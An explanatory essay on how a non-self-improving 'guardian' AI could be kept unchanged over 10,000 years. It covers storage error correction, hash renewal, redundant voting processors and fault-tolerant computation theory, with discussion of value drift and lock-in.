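# Keeping an AI agent unchanged through hardware replacement and reimplementation over thousands of years

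## Why an AI that never improves itself must still change machines

An AI agent is a computer system that takes in information about its surroundings, uses a trained neural network to help decide what to do, and acts through the tools its builders have connected to it. Most writing on how agents might change over long periods concerns those that learn or redesign themselves. A guardian, which is an AI with a lasting protective task such as keeping a civilisation safe from some catastrophe, is a simpler case because it never improves itself. Its makers want it to act the same way in its last century as in its first. But its machines wear out, and each time they do, someone has to move it onto new ones.

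A guardian AI is worth wanting because some disasters are so bad that even one is too many. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) give the example of a permanent ban on weapons of mass destruction. They add that an AI enforcing such a ban might not need to judge every borderline case as its creators would have, provided it stopped all the egregious uses and rarely interfered with ordinary life. Its makers may therefore be able to tolerate some changes in the AI, but it is difficult to know which ones.

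If the guardian has to run for 10,000 years and its operators replace the hardware every five, they will replace it about 2,000 times. Five years is an assumption, but even machines that lasted fifty would need 200 replacements. Programmable electronic computers have existed for roughly eighty years, or sixteen five-year cycles, so nearly all of the guardian's future machines will have designs that don't exist yet. A civilisation could avoid this by building the first design over and over. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a society could stay unchanged in this way, and they are especially confident about stability over millions of years on Earth because it is compatible with complete stagnation. But factories also wear out, so someone would have to copy the factory faithfully instead of the agent.

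Small risks add up over 2,000 moves. If each move has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of altering the agent unnoticed, the probability that it gets through all of them unaltered is 0.999 to the power 2,000, or about 14%. To raise that to 99%, the risk per move has to fall to about 1 in 200,000. Tomasik's *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky making a similar argument about self-modification, that an AI that does not prove its changes correct runs a new risk with each one and is effectively certain to fail over a billion changes. A guardian that never modifies itself avoids the risk from those changes, but it still faces the risk from the 2,000 moves.

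The risk of accumulated error is much lower if the operators compare each new copy with the archived original rather than with the previous copy. An error in one move then does not pass to the next, and the remaining risk depends on how often the comparison itself fails. Keeping several copies also helps. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) distinguishes two routes to indefinite survival, "being many or being smart", and assigns the first to natural selection and the second to singular subjects such as a civilisation. A guardian has one task, but its data can exist in many places, so it can use both routes.

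### What there is to preserve

A computer stores everything as bits, each of which is either 0 or 1. The agent consists of the following, all but the last of them held as bits:

- The weights. A weight is one of the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how strongly one unit of a neural network affects another. Training sets them, and in a guardian they then stay fixed.
- The inference program, which feeds an input through the network by multiplying and adding in a certain order. Programmers write it in a language people can read, and a compiler, itself a program, translates it into instructions for a particular processor. The processor's instruction set is the list of elementary operations it can carry out, with the bit pattern that stands for each. Code compiled for one instruction set generally will not run directly on a processor built for another.
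- The number formats. Neural networks mostly use floating point, which keeps a limited number of digits plus a scale, and rounds after each operation.
- The memory: whatever the agent has recorded since it started.
- The instructions that state its task and its limits.
- The inputs, meaning the sensors and data feeds through which it learns what is going on. Its tools belong here as well, since a guardian that can no longer act is not guarding anything.

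The number format matters because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding a second 4 leaves 1,000 again. If the machine adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real processors keep more digits than this, but a large network can need billions of such additions to produce one answer, and different processors group them differently. The output can therefore differ even when the weights are intact and the program is correct.

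Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, count an agent's identity record, its memory and its own body of code as the agent. They treat the neural network, including its weights, as replaceable, along with the software harness that runs it and the host computer. They moved an installed agent to another host, and replaced its model and harness together, going from Codex to Claude. The agent kept its identity, its memory and its record of past tasks. They do not claim that it behaved the same afterwards, and they allow that different models may differ in wording, competence and style. This division may well be right for a personal assistant, but it seems wrong for a guardian, because it treats the agent's judgement as replaceable when that is what the makers most wanted to keep.

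*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of persistence. An agent may keep its conversation, its unfinished task, its memories, its learned procedures or its authority to act without keeping the others. A guardian could move to a new machine with every weight intact and still lose the credentials it needs to do its job. The same survey finds much stronger public evidence for agents completing bounded episodes than for agents managing obligations over weeks or months, and nobody has experience with anything near 10,000 years.

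### Four sources of unintended change

Stored data decay when a magnetic region loses its orientation, a charge leaks away or a particle strikes a memory cell, turning a 0 into a 1. The harm depends on which bit changes. If a weight of 0.5 is stored in the common 32-bit floating-point format, flipping its lowest bit changes the weight by about one part in eight million, which will rarely matter. Flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns 0.5 into a number with 39 digits. Decay is at least easy to define, because the correct bits are fixed and operators can compare the stored data against them. The danger is that someone copies the damaged version and throws away the good one.

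A processor can also compute wrongly from sound data. A worn or badly made circuit can occasionally return a wrong result without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Checking the archived weights won't reveal the fault, because they are still intact. Restarting the agent from them on a healthy machine removes the fault, unless a wrong result has already entered the agent's memory or led it to act.

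Moving the agent to a new kind of processor can also change it. The operators have to recompile its programs or write new ones, and the new version may round differently, add numbers in a different order or contain a mistake. This can happen even when the stored bits match the master copy and the hardware works as designed. Every replica that runs the new version has the same alteration, so comparing the replicas with one another, which works well against scattered faults, will not detect it. Only a comparison with the old machine, or with a complete written definition of what the agent computes, can reveal the difference, and after a few centuries the old machine may not exist.

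Even with all of that under control, an agent with fixed weights can still change because it learns. If it writes down what it has seen and reads it back later, it will act differently in year 5,000 than in year 1, even if every bit is stored and processed correctly. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman write that error correction "does not protect against unpredictable changes that arise from correct processing of data". They suspect that an AI's goals may not be stored separately from the rest of its thinking. Human values seem to be spread over many heuristics and habits of thought, and if AI systems are similar, learning new facts could also change their goals. Goals also depend on concepts. For example, an instruction to prevent attacks on cities depends on what the agent considers a city, which could become unclear over 10,000 years.

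### The case that it can work

*AGI and Lock-in* contains the most developed argument that such preservation is possible. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, people could preserve detailed specifications of a wide variety of values without losing any information. They could also build institutions that competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Writing already lets the dead influence the living, but people could also ask a stored mind about new dilemmas. Nobody can find out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about a dilemma that a new technology creates, because they did not record enough.

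Their technical argument rests on digital error correction, which uses redundant data to detect and undo errors. If random damage strikes each copy of a bit independently, the chance that a majority go wrong falls exponentially with the number of copies. Repeating each stage of a computation on different hardware and keeping the most common result reduces processing errors in the same way. Storing copies in many distant places protects against fires and earthquakes, so only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy them all. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* similarly suggests keeping the weights of an AI that enforces a constitution in several locations, and reloading the original from time to time to check whether its working successors still hold to their goals.

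The argument assumes, among other things, that the data are discrete. Hardware can restore a bit that has drifted slightly from 0 because it is still recognisably a 0, but a quantity that can take any value has no nearest correct level to return to. The assumption is mild because almost all AI systems already use discrete numbers, and digital machines can imitate analogue ones to any desired precision.

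The errors, at least the small ones, also have to be independent. That is a reasonable assumption for stray bit flips. It fails when a meteor hits the whole computer, which is why the copies need to be far apart, and when every copy shares a mistake.

The scheme also needs a working industry. According to a calculation in the discussion under the forum version of *AGI and Lock-in*, modest redundancy could keep a large archive intact for a billion years, but only if a civilisation supplies electricity and replaces hardware as it fails. This condition is awkward for the guardian because replacing hardware is what creates the translation problem.

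The general argument is weakest on translation. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Hanson, 2022) quotes a passage in which the philosopher William MacAskill reasons that an AGI can survive changes of hardware because its software "can be copied with high fidelity". High-fidelity copying gets the same bits onto the new machine, but the mathematics of redundancy does not establish whether those bits will do the same thing there.

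Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider their argument about preserving information solid, but they are less sure about preserving goals, since they have no argument that identifies and excludes every possible source of drift. They argue mostly that such an institution is feasible. They discuss only briefly whether anyone is likely to build one, and they do not claim that building one would be good. One commenter on the forum objected that feasibility alone is not very informative, because if the only workable method gave up 99% of the future's potential value, that would be the more important fact. A single guardian would presumably require giving up far less, though the resources used for all the checking still matter.

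### Reasons for doubt

The economist Robin Hanson, in *More Than Death, Fear Decay*, argues that complex systems, including software, decay as they adapt to changing conditions. The exceptions, he says, are mostly systems that are small and simple, have stable surroundings, or receive enormous redesign effort. The computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2015) describes nearly the reverse process, in which unmaintained software loses its usefulness as its surroundings change. A guardian that never adapts should largely avoid the decay Hanson describes but be fully exposed to the kind Lemire describes. Its supporting programs could suffer from both, because engineers must rewrite them for each new machine.

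Other critics object that error correction works at the level of bits and does not carry over to the higher levels of a system, where errors are much harder to define. A related worry is what counts as the "same" system. A new version of an accounting program can be checked against the program's rules, but a learned system usually has no such description apart from its own weights and programs. If the new version answers one question in a million differently, it is unclear whether the operators have made a mistake or just built a slightly different machine. Zhao and Zhao ask whether an agent with a new model has migrated or died. Their answer depends on records and authority, and does not settle how much the agent's behaviour may differ.

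### Preserving an agent and preserving a good one

None of these methods improves the guardian. Exact copying preserves its flaws as well as its virtues, and the more accurate the copying, the longer the flaws last. Formation Research, an organisation that studies the risk of bad arrangements becoming permanent, likewise argues that each succession of human rulers brings some variation to a regime, and that a digital ruler with good error correction would remove it.

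Some flaws would stay hidden for a long time. A commenter on *AGI and Lock-in* imagines a civilisation whose fixed goal is to produce happiness. One of its AIs finds a convincing argument for a more efficient method, but the argument relies on a weakness in reasoning common among the civilisation's AIs, and the new method produces something other than happiness. This happens even though storage and processing work perfectly. A vote among copies would not help much, since the copies share the weakness.

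Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution might do best to resist all change except from a few endorsed sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. A guardian could have a channel for such changes, so that people could correct a fault that turns up in year 300. Its makers would have to protect this channel as carefully as the weights, because anyone who controlled it could change the guardian without damaging any stored bits.

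## Keeping the stored copy free of errors

Stored bits are probably the easiest part of a guardian to keep unchanged. A guardian with a trillion 16-bit weights has 1.6 × 10¹³ bits of weights, or 2 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk drive. The programs and instructions add little. The agent's memory could eventually add a lot, but the same methods apply to it.

### The repair cycle

The operators first divide the data into blocks, two million of them if each is one megabyte. For each block they compute a checksum, a short number they can recompute later to check whether the block has changed. A very simple checksum would add up all the numbers in the block and keep the last few digits of the total. It would catch most accidental changes, but it would miss an error that raised one number by 5 and lowered another by 5. Someone could also make offsetting changes like these to alter the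 block unnoticed. A cryptographic hash is a checksum designed so that nobody can find different data with the same value. The widely used SHA-256 reduces a block of any size to 256 bits, and random damage has only about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of leaving the hash unchanged.

The two million hashes can decay too, so the operators arrange them in a tree. They join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair, then pair up the results and hash those. After 21 rounds they have a single hash, called the root, which depends on every bit in the archive. The root is 64 characters long when written out, so every site can print it in books or carve it in stone. If two sites' roots differ, they compare the two hashes just below the root, follow the branch where the hashes differ, and reach the damaged block in 21 steps without sending each other the data. The site whose hashes produce the recorded root has the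 good block.

Repair also needs spare data. The operators can keep several full copies, or they can use an erasure code, which turns the data into N pieces, any K of which are enough to reconstruct it. Suppose the data are the numbers 3 and 5. A straight line with these heights at positions 1 and 2 has heights 7 and 9 at positions 3 and 4. If the operators store each of the four numbers on a separate drive, they can lose any two drives and still recover the 3 and the 5 by drawing the line through the two remaining points. Real codes use curves through many more points, and arithmetic that keeps the numbers within a fixed range. The operators must know which pieces are bad, which they can find out by checking the hashes.

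Erasure codes can be much more efficient than copying. Resch (2018), in *physics question*, a post to a futurist mailing list, gives a formula for the average time until a system loses data for good. If a drive lasts F years on average, and replacing and refilling it takes a time R, then

average time to data loss = F / (K × C(N, K)) × (F/R)^(N−K)

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K pieces out of N. Resch takes a drive that lasts 25 years and needs three days to rebuild. Two full copies (K = 1, N = 2) then last about 38,000 years on average. A code with K = 3 and N = 5 lasts about 7.7 million years, even though it takes up only 1.67 times the original space instead of twice. Here F/R is about 3,000, and each additional spare piece raises the exponent by one. This is also why quick repair matters: halving the rebuilding time helps as much as doubling F/R in any other way.

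A system that lasts an average of 38,000 years before losing its data still has about a 23% chance of losing it within 10,000 years.

Once the hashes and spares are in place, the operators scrub the data by reading every block of every copy on a regular schedule, hashing it, and comparing the result with the tree. When a block fails, they fetch the same block from another copy or rebuild it from the pieces of the code, check the hash of the replacement, and only then overwrite the bad block. Overwriting before checking can spread damage from one site to all the others.

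### How many copies it takes

Finnveden calculated the billion-year estimate mentioned earlier for a petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits), assuming an error rate of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ flips per bit per day. That rate is for a computer's working memory, and storage built for stability could probably do better. The system keeps N copies of each bit and once a day resets them all to the majority value.

With one copy, a bit has only a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years without flipping, so the data are lost. With three copies, an error survives only if two copies of the same bit flip on the same day. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is 3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)², or about 7 × 10⁻²² per bit per day. Over 365 billion days and 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, this still produces about two million wrong bits. With five copies, three have to flip on the same day. This can happen in ten ways, so the probability is 10 ×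 (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³, or about 3 × 10⁻³² per bit per day. The whole petabyte then has about a 99.99% chance of lasting a billion years without a single wrong bit.

The same arithmetic is much kinder to the guardian, whose data are smaller and whose task is shorter.

| Copies of each bit | A petabyte for a billion years | The guardian's 2 terabytes for 10,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | About half the bits wrong, so nothing is left | About 880 million flips |
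| 3 | A million or so wrong bits | 4% chance of any wrong bit |
| 5 | 0.01% chance of any wrong bit | 0.0000000002% chance (2 × 10⁻¹²) of any wrong bit |

With a single copy, the 880 million flips would damage roughly one weight in 1,100. About 55 million of them would hit the highest bit of an exponent, and the network would almost certainly stop working.

Most of the benefit comes from the daily repair. If the operators left the copies alone for 10,000 years and took a majority vote only at the end, the result would contain about 144,000 wrong bits with three copies and about 26 with five.

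Majority voting also leaves the hashes unused when operators have them. If three copies of a block are all damaged in different places, operators can try the possible combinations at the few points where the copies disagree until the hash matches. Repair then fails only if the same bit has flipped in all three copies between two scrubs. For the guardian, the risk of this is about 2 × 10⁻¹³ over 10,000 years, ten times lower than with voting among five copies.

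Finnveden adds sites to protect against losses other than stray bit flips. Suppose there are five, and each has a 0.1% chance per day of losing its copy to an earthquake or a careless deletion. This rate is deliberately pessimistic, at about one loss per site every three years. If the operators notice and restore a lost copy within a day, the data is lost only when all five sites fail on the same day, which has about a 0.04% chance of happening in a billion years. Five copies of each bit at each of five sites makes 25 copies in all. Someone in the same discussion worried that a civilisation would weaken itself by giving up 24/25 of its storage to spares. Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files need this treatment. A guardian's weights are a good example.

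### Failures that reach every copy

All these results assume that the copies fail independently. Suppose that some event, such as a world war or a flaw in a repair program that every site runs, also has a one-in-a-million chance each year of destroying every copy at once. Over 10,000 years, this event alone gives a 1% chance of losing everything, about five billion times the risk from stray flips with five copies. Adding more copies would not reduce this risk if the same event destroys those too. Over a billion years, such an event would happen about a thousand times on average, so the chance of avoiding it is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero.

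The 99.99% figure relies almost entirely on the assumption that the copies fail independently. Adding copies helps a great deal up to about five, but after that the result depends almost entirely on how much the copies have in common.

Causes much smaller than a war can damage every copy at once, such as a bug in the program that writes repaired blocks. Suppose one bit flip in a million has such a cause and changes the same bit in every copy. Out of 880 million flips, about 880 would then be errors that voting among the copies can't correct. The hashes would reveal them, but there would be no good copy left to repair from.

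Operators can reduce the risk of a single failure affecting every copy by making the copies different from one another. They can use drives from several manufacturers, repair programs written by separate teams, sites under separate management, and some copies that no program can write to. It is hard to say how much this helps. Reducing the shared risk to one in a million over 10,000 years would require a rate of one in ten billion per year, which operators could not establish from experience. Eighty years of computing without such a failure would only rule out, with 95% confidence, rates above about 4% per year.

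### Rosenthal's argument that nobody can prove it

David Rosenthal, who worked on digital archives at Stanford University's libraries, made a general argument about the limits of such evidence in *Bit Preservation* (2010), long before the debate about lock-in. He was answering people who called preserving bits a solved problem, and he set them a target he considered modest, a 50% chance of keeping a petabyte undamaged for a century.

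A stored bit can be modeled as a radioactive atom, with a small, constant chance of flipping. Its half-life is the time after which it has a 50% chance of having flipped. For the 8 × 10¹⁵ bits in a petabyte to have an even chance of all surviving 100 years, each needs a half-life of 8 × 10¹⁵ × 100 = 8 × 10¹⁷ years, about 60 million times the age of the universe. To test for this half-life within a year, engineers would have to watch about a thousand petabyte systems, and they would expect to find a single flipped bit in only a handful of them. Their comparisons of the stored bits with the originals would also have to be accurate to better than one error in 10¹⁹. Rosenthal estimates in *Unreliability At Scale* (2021) that such a test would cost around a thousand times as much as the system.

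Manufacturers' reliability figures therefore come from models. Sun Microsystems advertised an average of 2.4 million years before one of its storage products lost data, while its sales terms disclaimed all liability for lost data. Rosenthal points out that this average could be accurate even if three systems in ten lost data in their first year.

The measurements Rosenthal cites show much lower reliability than the models predict. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, wrote about 97 petabytes to its storage systems and checked them over six months. It found about 190 megabytes of silent corruption, two-thirds of which was still there when the data was read again. Rosenthal calculates that the half-life of a bit in those systems was at most 2 × 10⁸ years, at least a billion times too short for his petabyte.

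Finnveden's error rate for a single unprotected bit implies a half-life of about 1.3 × 10⁸ years, which looks reasonable next to CERN's figure. But most of CERN's systems were disk arrays with built-in redundancy, which should have done far better than a single unprotected bit if failures were independent.

A study of 1.5 million drives from the storage company NetApp found over 400,000 cases of silent corruption in 41 months. More than 30,000 of them were detected only while an array was being rebuilt, when some of the redundant data might already have been missing. Rosenthal notes that failures cluster in space and time, and that every study of storage software he reviewed had found bugs that could cause data loss. Operator error reportedly accounted for three-quarters of all data loss incidents at the San Diego Supercomputer Center over 20 years.

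Moving data to a new system every five years exposes the bits to as much risk over a century as leaving them in one system, and each move can add errors of its own. Rosenthal calls it a fallacy to think that regular migration makes the task easier because each system has to keep the data for only five years. In a comment under *Archival Storage* (2025), the text of a talk he gave at Berkeley, he reports that the Library of Congress was finding hash mismatches at a rate of about one in a million while moving its preservation storage to Amazon's cloud. If the guardian's one-megabyte blocks failed at that rate, each move would produce about two bad blocks, and 2,000 moves would produce about 4,000. Operators could find and recopy the bad blocks by comparing every block with the hash tree, but without that comparison all 4,000 would remain.

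Rosenthal's argument refutes any claim to have proved that an archive will last, but it does not show that the archive will fail. On Finnveden's assumptions, three copies with daily repair give a bit half-life of about 3 × 10¹⁸ years, which is longer than Rosenthal requires. No feasible experiment could confirm or contradict that figure. The true half-life depends on failures that affect several copies at once, which the calculation leaves out.

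The operators can also check that the data are intact today, without proving that they will stay intact, by hashing the whole archive and comparing the result with the original root hash. A guardian could in principle pass this check every day for 10,000 years even if no one had good grounds to predict that it would.

The part of the argument about cost also applies less to a guardian than to a library. Rosenthal's practical advice is to keep more copies, make them more independent and audit them more often, and he warns that all of this gets harder as the data grow. He calls bit preservation "fundamentally a question of budgets". But the guardian's 2 terabytes are only a five-hundredth of a petabyte. *Archival Storage* gives a price of $10,900 to keep a petabyte for a year in Amazon's cheapest archive service. At that price, one copy of the guardian would cost about $22 a year and 25 copies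 about $545. Frequent reading would cost more, because these services charge heavily for retrieving data. Even so, a civilisation is very unlikely to run out of money for storing its guardian, though it may struggle to pay competent people to look after it for 10,000 years.

### Storage in glass

Finnveden's scheme does not protect the data on a drive left in a vault until its magnetism has faded. A storage medium that lasted 10,000 years would solve this problem, and Microsoft's Project Silica has come closest to producing one.

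Microsoft's Project Silica stores data by firing extremely short laser pulses into a plate of glass. Each altered spot takes one of several distinguishable forms, so it can hold more than one bit. A microscope photographs the spots, and a machine-learning program converts the images back into bits. Allison, Anderson and colleagues describe the latest version in *Laser writing in glass for dense, fast and efficient archival data storage*, and Rosenthal reviews their figures in *Microsoft's Project Silica* (2026). A plate 12 centimetres square and 2 millimetres thick holds 4.84 terabytes if it is made of pure fused silica, or 2.02 terabytes if it is made of borosilicate, the glass used in oven doors. The borosilicate plate has just enough room for the guardian's weights, and writing them with a single laser beam would take about ten days.

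The researchers estimated the lifetime by heating written borosilicate to between 440 and 500 °C, measuring how fast the spots faded, and projecting the trend down to lower temperatures. They estimate more than 10,000 years at 290 °C and longer still at room temperature. This covers only fading from heat. The study left out mechanical stress and chemical corrosion, so a plate could fail much sooner from either.

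It isn't clear whether anyone will sell the system. Microsoft Research's *Project Silica’s advances in glass storage technology* (2026) announced that the research phase was complete. *Project Silica* (Black, 2026), a presentation by the project's research director, describes the path to a product as "gated only by the laser", meaning that the lasers are still too expensive. Rosenthal thinks the research is excellent but expects the system to fail commercially, because archives are too small a market to bring down the price of lasers and magnetic tape is well established. This matters less for a guardian than for a cloud company, because the guardian's operators need only a few dozen plates, and suitable lasers start at around $50,000.

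Rosenthal makes a more basic objection in *Archival Storage*, where he calls nearly immortal media a "seductive but impractical idea". Even if glass doesn't decay, a single copy in it is as exposed as any other to fire, flood, earthquake and insiders, so an archive still needs several copies, as well as erasure codes. Most errors that reach users come from the layers of the system above the medium. He also argues that cost usually decides how long a medium stays in use. Operators replace disks after about five years even though the magnetic record would last 25, and when Seagate built drives with a 25-year life, nobody would pay extra for them.

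Black lists freedom from copying and scrubbing among the advantages of glass. This seems right as far as fading goes, but someone would still have to read the plates now and then to find out which had cracked or disappeared. The readers would wear out as well. And the program that decodes the images is itself a trained model, so the operators would have to keep a copy of it somewhere other than in the glass that it decodes. (Whether anyone in the distant future could still run the data is a separate difficulty.)

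Glass is probably best used for the master copy. Several sites can hold glass plates that they rarely touch, while the working copies stay on ordinary drives with frequent scrubbing. No program can rewrite a plate, so a bug that damaged every working copy in the same way would not affect the plates. Adding more disks would not reduce the risk of this kind of shared failure.

### Renewing hashes before someone breaks them

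Hashes protect a guardian's weights from accidental damage more permanently than from deliberate substitution. SHA-256 will detect a stray bit flip as reliably in year 9,000 as it does now. But it protects against substitution only while nobody knows how to find different data with the same hash, and mathematicians may learn how. An attacker could then replace the weights with others that produce the same hash, and the daily check would not detect the change.

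SHA-1, the hash function that Rosenthal used as his example in 2010, dates from 1995. In 2017 researchers produced a collision, which is a pair of different files, both chosen by them, with the same SHA-1 hash. Matching the hash of a file that somebody else has already archived is harder, so a collision often serves as an early warning. But an attacker who helped to prepare the original archive could have used a collision directly, by making a harmless version and a harmful one with the same hash.

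The operators can stay ahead of this by renewing the hashes in time. Call the archived data D and the original function H1. In the first year they compute H1(D) and obtain a timestamp for it, which is a digitally signed statement that this hash existed on this date. Some centuries later H1 begins to look weak, though nobody can yet forge data for it. The operators then do the following:

1. They check the stored data against H1(D) one last time.
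2. They compute a new hash, using a stronger function H2, over the data, the old hash and the old timestamp together.
3. They obtain a new timestamp for the result and distribute it to every site.

Even after somebody breaks H1, the new timestamp shows that D and its old hash existed together before anybody could have forged the match, so D must be the original. The same reasoning applies to H3 and every later hash function.

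Two mistakes would defeat the renewal. The operators might hash only the old hash value, to avoid reading 2 terabytes. A forged file with the same H1 value would then pass the new check as well as the old one. They might also renew too late, after an attacker has already swapped the data. The new hash would then match the forged data, and so would the hash from every later renewal.

The signatures on timestamps can weaken too. If the hash function is still sound, the operators can obtain a fresh timestamp over the old one without reading the data again. Even a full renewal, which hashes all the data again, is not much work. Rosenthal estimated that custom hardware could compute SHA-1 for a petabyte in a month, and at that speed 2 terabytes would take about an hour and a half. If every hash function lasted only 22 years, as SHA-1 did, the guardian would need about 450 renewals in 10,000 years,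 fewer than its 2,000 changes of hardware.

The hard part is knowing when to renew, because an attacker who breaks a function has good reason to keep it secret. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name any algorithms or mention hash functions, so their statement is not evidence that any hash has failed. They say the weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now. The most worrying detail for an archive is that the weaknesses are mathematical and have always existed, so somebody else could have found them earlier and kept silent.

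Newer methods are not automatically safer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected.

A guardian's operators should therefore not wait until a hash function is publicly broken. They can hash the data with two functions built on unrelated mathematics, so that a forger has to defeat both at once, and renew each on a fixed schedule. They can also compare the working copies with the glass plates bit by bit, which requires no cryptography. An attacker could get past that check only by replacing the plates at every site with false ones.

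## Getting correct results from processors that fail silently

A faulty processor can give a wrong result without raising an error, which is called silent data corruption. It is harder to catch than a damaged file because operators know what the stored bits should be, but nobody knows the right answer to a new question until the guardian has worked it out. The only general check is to repeat the work, preferably on another machine, and compare the results.

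### Voting among three machines

If two machines disagree, the operators know that one of them is wrong but not which. With three machines they can take the majority result, which engineers call triple modular redundancy. Suppose each machine works correctly throughout some period with probability R, and the machines fail independently. All three work with probability R³, and exactly two work with probability 3R²(1 − R). With a perfect voting circuit, the system's reliability is therefore

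R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³

For R = 0.99 this gives 0.9997, so the risk of failure falls from 1 in 100 to 3 in 10,000. For R = 0.5 it gives exactly 0.5, and below that voting lowers reliability, so three machines with R = 0.4 have a joint reliability of 0.35. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, concluded that redundancy greatly improves already reliable equipment but can make unreliable equipment worse.

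This causes trouble over long periods, because every machine's R eventually drops below one half. If machines fail at a constant rate and last M years on average, then R = e^(−t/M) after t years, and the formula becomes

R(t) = 3e^(−2t/M) − 2e^(−3t/M)

The average life of the system is the area under this curve, which is 3M/2 − 2M/3 = 5M/6. Three machines with voting therefore last a shorter time on average than one machine alone. The first of the three fails after M/3 on average, and one of the remaining two fails after another M/2. One machine still works at that point, but it can't form a majority. If each machine lasts five years on average, the trio lasts an average of four years and two months. Its chance of still working is higher than a single machine's only for the first three and a half years.

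Repairing failed machines lets a trio keep its majority for much longer. If each machine lasts five years on average, one of the three fails about every 20 months. If the operators replace it within a day, the trio loses its majority only when one of the other two fails during that day, which has a probability of about 1 in 900. The average time until this happens is roughly M²/(6r), where M is a machine's average life and r is the repair time, or about 1,500 years. That is too short for a guardian meant to last 10,000 years. With five machines and the same one-day repair, the average rises to about half a million years, and the risk of ever losing the majority in 10,000 years is about 2%. If that happens, the operators can restart from the stored weights, but the guardian could do harm before they do.

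### Voters that can also fail

The voting circuit can fail too, so with a single voter, one fault could still corrupt the result. Using three voters avoids this. Each voter receives the results of all three machines and passes the majority result to one machine in the next stage. A broken voter then corrupts the input of only one machine, and the next round of voting removes the error.

Voting at many points inside a computer is also much better than voting once at the end. Lyons and Vanderkulk consider a computer that has a 37% chance of running for as long as its own average life. Tripling the whole computer lowers this to about 31%. If engineers divide it into 60 equal modules and triple each one, with perfect voters in between, the chance rises to 95%, because two faults now do harm only if they strike the same module. With voters that are 99.9% reliable, reaching 95% takes 67 modules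 and 3.2 times the original hardware. The chance peaks at 98.8%, with 1,000 modules and six times the hardware, because dividing the machine further only adds more voters that can fail.

Before the guardian's command reaches a lock or a radio transmitter, three signals have to be combined into one. The part that combines them is the last single point of failure. Engineers can't remove it, but they can make it far simpler than a processor.

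### Reliable circuits from unreliable parts

Tripling works when the individual parts are reliable. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), John von Neumann considered a harder case, in which every component, including those that do the correcting, has a constant chance of error each time it operates.

He replaced each wire with a bundle of wires that should all carry the same bit. After each operation, a restoring stage takes small random samples of wires from the bundle and outputs the majority value of each sample. In a simplified version, suppose 10% of the wires are wrong, each sample has three wires, and the majority gates themselves err 1% of the time. About 3.7% of the wires are wrong after one restoring stage and 1.4% after two. The figure then stays just above 1%, so errors don't build up. If the gates err 20% of the time,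 the share of wrong wires instead climbs towards one half, at which point the bundle carries no information. In this version, restoring stages can keep errors from building up only if the gates err less than one time in six.

Bundling wires enlarges a circuit of N gates by a factor proportional to only log(N/δ), where δ is the highest acceptable probability that the circuit fails. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) credits the argument to von Neumann and its rigorous proof to Dobrushin and Ortyukov. A computation of w operations therefore takes about w log w operations when its parts are unreliable. Von Neumann's restoring stage needed random wiring, but later researchers found explicit wiring plans. *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (2023) refers readers to a 1988 survey by Pippenger for these plans.

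The necessary redundancy grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations, so a guardian can run far longer with little extra redundancy. If it performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 3 × 10²² in a year. Running for 10,000 years instead of one multiplies the number of operations by 10,000 but increases the necessary redundancy by less than a fifth. In practice nobody would build a guardian this way, since the gates in a modern processor are already extremely reliable and voting among whole machines is simpler. The theorem matters because it shows that errors need not ruin a computation, however long it runs.

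### Memory that repairs itself

Von Neumann's circuits pass information forward once and then stop, but stored information has to survive noise indefinitely. The mathematician Péter Gács (1986) points out that it decays unless something actively maintains it. He showed that this maintenance can work even if every part of the machine is prone to errors.

His machine is a cellular automaton, a row of identical cells that each repeatedly update their state based on their own state and their neighbours'. At every step, each cell has a small constant probability of taking a wrong state. A simple rule can repair an isolated error by copying from the neighbours. But if the row is long and enough time passes, chance will produce an unbroken stretch of wrong cells too long for that rule to repair, because a cell in the middle has only wrong neighbours to copy. *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization*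 calls these stretches islands. For a long time it seemed likely that islands would eventually erase all the information in any such row.

Gács refuted this with a hierarchy. The cells form groups, and each group simulates one cell of a larger, similar automaton. Those larger cells form still larger groups, and so on. An island too large for the repair rule at one level is a small error at a higher level, where the larger cells can repair it and rebuild the structure below. Repairing bigger islands takes more levels, but such islands are much rarer. The row can therefore retain information about its starting state forever, even though every cell keeps making errors at a fixed rate.

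The proof makes strong assumptions. Errors have to be rare enough, and they can't strike many cells together much more often than independent errors would. All the cells have to work on repairs at once. Only an infinitely long row can keep the information forever, though a finite one can keep it for a very long time.

The assumption that faults are temporary matters more for real machines. Under it, a cell in a wrong state still follows the correct rule at the next step, but a burnt-out transistor stays broken. Gács (1989), in *Self-correcting two-dimensional arrays*, gave reasons to expect that many of the techniques would also work for permanent faults, but he did not claim to have proved it.

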